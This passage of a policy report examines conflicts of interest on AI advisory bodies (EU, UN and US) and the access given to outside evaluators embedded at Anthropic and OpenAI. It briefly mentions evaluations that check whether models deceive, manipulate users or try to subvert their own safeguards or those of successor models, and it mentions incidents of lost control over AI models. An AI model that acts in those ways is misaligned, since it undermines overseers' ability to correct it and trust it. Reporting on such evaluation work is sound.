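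It is also unclear how far the ban on contracts extends. Marius Hobbhahn, a panel member, is chief executive of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. In November 2026 Apollo announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. The ban concerns the expert's own contracts, and members serve in a personal capacity, so an agreement between Apollo and OpenAI may fall outside it. There is no evidence that the agreement has affected Hobbhahn's advice. But if the AI Office wanted advice on an OpenAI model, the Commission would have good reason to ask someone else.

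Campaigners had asked for a stricter approach before the Commission wrote these rules. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties argued that AI companies had funded so much academic work that the Commission could not manage conflicts and would have to eliminate them. It suggested that experts with conflicts join a separate stakeholder forum instead. By contrast, *Europe's advanced AI strategy depends on a scientific panel*, published by Tech Policy Press, argued that the best AI experts often have grants or testing contracts from companies, and that this need not matter if enough of their colleagues have no such ties and the panel is impartial as a group.

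The Commission's rules fall between these positions. They exclude some of the testers the second writer wanted, but still leave the Commission to manage conflicts from research funding. ICCL also warned that companies could overturn decisions in court if the panel was not impartial, and cited a 2024 judgment in a pharmaceutical case. That gives companies a reason to expose an adviser who is biased against them, but much less reason to expose one biased in their favour, although a competitor might do so.

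### Independent of companies but not of the Commission

The panel can ask for a company's internal documents, but only through the Commission. To make a request, a member working on a particular task needs the support of at least a third of the panel (20 of its 60 members). The AI Office then decides, normally within two weeks, whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If it refuses, it must give the panel its reasons. The panel needs a majority of its members (at least 31) to issue an alert, and the AI Office can close the alert without acting.

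These powers are greater than those of most advisory bodies, including the Texas council. They would be less useful if companies had already won over the AI Office, because that office supplies the panel's secretariat, polices its members' conflicts of interest and decides what they may see. Members who hope for a second term also have a reason not to displease the Commission. The main protection is that the secretariat must publish the panel's opinions, except where doing so would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or the EU's "strategic interests". Outsiders can therefore often tell when the Commission has ignored its advisers.

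The panel has already started work. The European Commission called a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which people had lost control of AI models. It is too early to tell whether the panel's advice is more independent than that of other bodies.

### A separate forum for stakeholders

Companies have seats on the Advisory Forum, a separate body that advises the European Commission and the member states' representatives on the AI Act as a whole. The Commission selected 174 members from more than 700 applications by businesses, universities and civil society groups. The forum must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026).

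The AI Act requires the forum to balance commercial and non-commercial interests. In *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which has a member on the forum, counts 36 members from organisations registered as non-profit, or 21% of the total. ECNL argues that this leaves too few seats for groups that defend the public's rights. The figure is only a rough guide to balance, because the other 138 members include academics as well as companies, and a trade association can register as a non-profit.

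The Commission took nine months after applications closed to choose the members, and this delay may have mattered as much as the number of seats. ECNL points out that the forum therefore could not comment on guidelines and amendments that the EU worked on in early 2026. Companies with lobbyists in Brussels had other ways to comment that many smaller groups lacked.

### The Siemens chairman as AI envoy

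The Commission's strict rule for scientists does not apply to all its advisers. In early June 2026 it confirmed that Jim Hagemann Snabe, chairman of the German industrial company Siemens, would be its envoy for industrial AI, advising on how to speed up companies' use of AI. The post is unpaid and runs until 31 March 2027.

Forty-one centre-left members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to publish the AI envoy's declaration of interests and its own assessment of his conflicts, according to *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Some lawmakers said that Siemens had tried to weaken the AI Act while Parliament was considering it. Four campaign groups also wrote to the Commission. Their letter, *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (The Good Lobby, 2026), cited a Commission rule that special advisers' outside activities must not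 conflict with their duties. The groups later listed his seats on the boards of Bloom Energy, which supplies power to data centres, and Temasek, an investment fund with holdings across the digital industry.

The Commission replied publicly that it did not consider the Siemens post a conflict of interest. Snabe would step back from the advisory boards of Google Cloud and the AI software company C3.ai during his term. Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026) reports that the Commission also promised safeguards for when he returned to industry. A spokesman said the Commission fully supported the AI Act and that the envoy was "there for the other side", meaning innovation.

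That reply is partly reasonable, because an adviser on industrial uses of AI needs to know industry, and Snabe does not enforce the act. But Siemens could gain from advice on how to promote industrial AI. Snabe suspended two advisory roles and kept the chairmanship, which was his largest conflict of interest.

The Commission had not answered the campaigners' letter by 10 September, when the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry. MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman asked the Commission to reply. In *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026), one of the campaigners called on the Commission to cancel the envoy's appointment immediately.

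The Ombudsman is outside the Commission and publishes findings but cannot order the Commission to follow them. In 2015 the Ombudsman found that the Commission had failed to deal with conflict of interest concerns about another special adviser, the German politician Edmund Stoiber. The same kind of dispute arose 11 years later, which suggests the finding did not change the Commission's practice enough.

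### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve until February 2029 and must publish an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Unlike the EU's panel, the UN panel does not advise an office that enforces rules on AI companies, so the industry would gain less directly from influencing it. Governments may still rely on its reports when they write such rules.

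Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, then proposed 40 names, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. This process divides the power of appointment more widely than in Brussels, where the Commission runs the call for candidates, picks the members and receives their advice.

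UN panel members must disclose conflicts of interest, but they are allowed to work for AI companies. CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* lists as members Joelle Barral, a research director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a scientist at a Microsoft laboratory that applies AI to humanitarian and environmental problems. Neither could join the EU's panel while holding that job. Guterres described the UN body as "fully independent", and members serve in a personal capacity, but the companies still pay Barral's and Tadesse's salaries. Two members out of 40 cannot control a report, though they could have more influence over a chapter they helped to write.

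In the documented dispute over a conflict of interest, Ukraine objected to a different expert, whom Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. According to the UN account of the meeting, a delegate complained that the expert had close links with Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank. Mexico's representative defended the selection as careful and well balanced, and regretted that anyone had requested a vote on the whole list.

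Members of the assembly could raise concerns in public before the appointment, which is more than most outsiders can do about an advisory committee. But a government that objected to one name on the list of 40 had to decide whether to vote against the other 39 as well.

### Trump's science council and White House waivers

Trump re-established the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) by executive order in January 2025. In March 2026 the White House named the council's first 13 members, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Google co-founder Sergey Brin, Larry Ellison of Oracle and the investor Marc Andreessen. Twelve were executives, founders or investors, and the thirteenth, the physicist John Martinis, had co-founded a quantum computing company.

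The council is subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act's rules on open meetings and records. Its members are also subject to the federal conflict of interest rules, but these still let executives advise on a lot, because they apply to a "particular matter", such as a contract or a rule aimed at a specific industry, and not to broad questions like whether the country should train more engineers.

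As with company scientists on the EPA's boards, Huang's position at Nvidia would probably not prevent him from discussing a rule that treated all chipmakers alike. The exemption that allows this covers his job but not his investments, so because of his Nvidia shares he would have to stay out of the discussion or get a waiver, like an FDA adviser with shares. Members normally report their finances confidentially, but the public can ask for copies of waivers.

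The best-known White House waivers on AI went to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025. He worked for the government part-time and kept working at his investment firm. He and the firm sold some of their holdings, and the White House issued waivers in March and June 2025 that let him work on cryptocurrency and AI policy while keeping the rest. To grant waivers to an employee in his position, officials had to find that the remaining interests were not substantial enough to affect the integrity of his work.

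In November 2025 the *New York Times* reported that Sacks still had 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman said he had complied with the ethics rules, and Sacks denied using the job to benefit himself. The number of investments is a poor guide to their value, and a small stake may not influence anyone's decisions. But the administration that wanted Sacks in the job also decided whether his interests were small enough to be acceptable, and it did not need an independent body to agree.

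Sacks gave up the role in March 2026, after using up the days a part-time adviser can serve, and continued as co-chair of PCAST. Thrasher (2026) reports in *President Trump announces plans to create an 'AI Force'* that in September Trump announced plans to appoint an "AI czar" to oversee the industry. The terms of that appointment will matter because a part-time adviser can keep an outside job, as Sacks did, while a full-time presidential appointee generally cannot earn outside income.

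| | EU scientific panel | UN scientific panel | US president's council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | European Commission | General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list | The president |
| Members | 60 | 40 | 13 named in March 2026 |
| Industry ties | No jobs with AI providers, and no contracts that could affect independence | At least two employees of large AI companies | All 13 have business ties to technology companies |
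| Disclosure | Public declarations | Members must disclose conflicts | Confidential forms, with waivers available on request |
| Publication | Opinions, membership and hearings | Annual report | Open meetings and committee records |
| Who can act on a conflict | The AI Office, including by dismissal | The General Assembly, when it appoints members | Government ethics officials, through recusal or a waiver |

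None of these bodies has to assess whether industry has captured it. The EU panel has the closest duty: it must review its rules of procedure at least every two years to see whether they help it work effectively. Members could use that review to discuss industry influence, but they would need the secretariat's agreement to change the rules. The Texas clause on capture is unusual because it at least lists the subject among an AI council's purposes.

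### Evaluators inside AI companies

Public advisers often depend on facts that only AI companies have. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. These evaluators examine the companies' models and safety practices, not the conduct of public officials, but their reports could help governments rely less on the companies' own accounts.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the technical case for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Outsiders used to test a model shortly before its public release. By then the company may have been using it internally for months, and some of the most serious risks arise in that period. The risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and testers cannot judge those from the finished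 model alone. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it does such evaluations, but the reasoning is sound.

Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic compared the team to resident bank examiners. Six METR employees received equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require METR to remove some sensitive information.

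The first major report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

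These rights prevent Anthropic from burying an unwelcome conclusion, as Dudley was able to do with the Beim report, or secretly removing the evidence for one. But readers still cannot check METR's reasoning. If METR based a conclusion on five internal measurements and Anthropic removed four, the public would learn what METR thought and that most of its evidence was missing. METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement as well as its honesty.

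Another objection to the comparison with bank examiners is that examiners have a legal right to be in a bank, whereas Anthropic invited METR and can withdraw the invitation. Gyges (2026) makes this objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and adds that METR has too few staff and too many personal connections to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff.

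Those are the conditions for cultural capture, and full access could strengthen them. The resident examiners at the New York Fed had legal authority and still became deferential. METR published its ties and described the redactions, which is a good sign, but this does not show how the ties affect the team's judgement.

Money may be less of a problem. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which should make it easier for METR to risk losing access to one company. Anthropic also uses Accenture, a consulting firm that helps its clients adopt Anthropic's models, as an evaluator. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms.

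### Narrower access at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised outside evaluators employee-level access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described a pilot with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. The protocols also cover conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and ways to settle disputes.

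Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to find out how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which evaluators look for attempts by models to subvert their own safeguards or those of their successors. These are useful questions, but evaluators with a fixed subject and a closing date cannot easily follow an unexpected lead into another part of the company.

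NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He praised the choice of evaluators and noted that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily, but wrote that the company seemed to be retreating from a stronger commitment. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's warning that OpenAI had narrowed the project, so Apollo might be unable to tell whether the models could act against users.

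Apollo could give that warning because it had negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This right is valuable because evaluators who report no problem may have been unable to look in the right place. But it does not give them more access. If a regulator treated a narrow assessment as a general assurance of safety, the company would have influenced the regulator by choosing what the evaluators could see.

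### Do advisers need to work for the industry?

The main argument for letting industry employees sit on advisory bodies is that they know things other people don't. AI companies keep unreleased models, training methods and many test results to themselves, and models change quickly. A panel of outsiders may spend time on problems the companies have already solved, or miss new ones. The Tech Policy Press contributor complained that many earlier European expert groups had consisted of generalists too far from the technology.

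This is a strong reason to hear from company employees but a weaker one to let them vote. The EU panel can hold a hearing with companies and other stakeholders if at least three members ask for one, and the secretariat must publish who took part and what they concluded. Industry representatives on the FDA's drug committees can likewise join discussions without voting. Both arrangements let companies correct factual errors or explain what a rule would cost them.

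Appointing a company employee may not give a panel the information it lacks. Employment contracts usually prohibit staff from revealing trade secrets, so a Google DeepMind scientist on a public panel probably cannot tell colleagues about an unreleased model. The EU panel can seek such information through a request that the Commission can back with fines, which is slower but does not require a member to break a contract. Evaluators embedded in a company can also provide it, as long as the company lets them report what they learn.

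Giving industry members a vote may still inform a panel in ways a hearing would not. Companies choose whom to send to a hearing, and their representatives may answer only what the panel asks. A member who works in the industry could tell colleagues which questions to ask, and would be there when they drafted the advice. Nobody seems to have compared the quality of advice on AI from bodies with and without industry votes, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

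How much harm a conflict of interest does depends on the subject. Huang knows a great deal about how quickly the United States could build more AI chips, and his advice on that could be useful even though Nvidia would profit. If he advised on whether the government should restrict sales of those chips, he would be advising on his own company's revenue. PCAST could hear his evidence on both questions and let other members decide the second, but its members come almost entirely from technology companies and their investors, so few of them have no stake in the industry.

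Former employees are a partial alternative. They know how AI companies work, and people like Brundage can serve on the EU panel without working for one. But their technical knowledge goes out of date quickly, and they may still own shares in the company they left or have close friends there.
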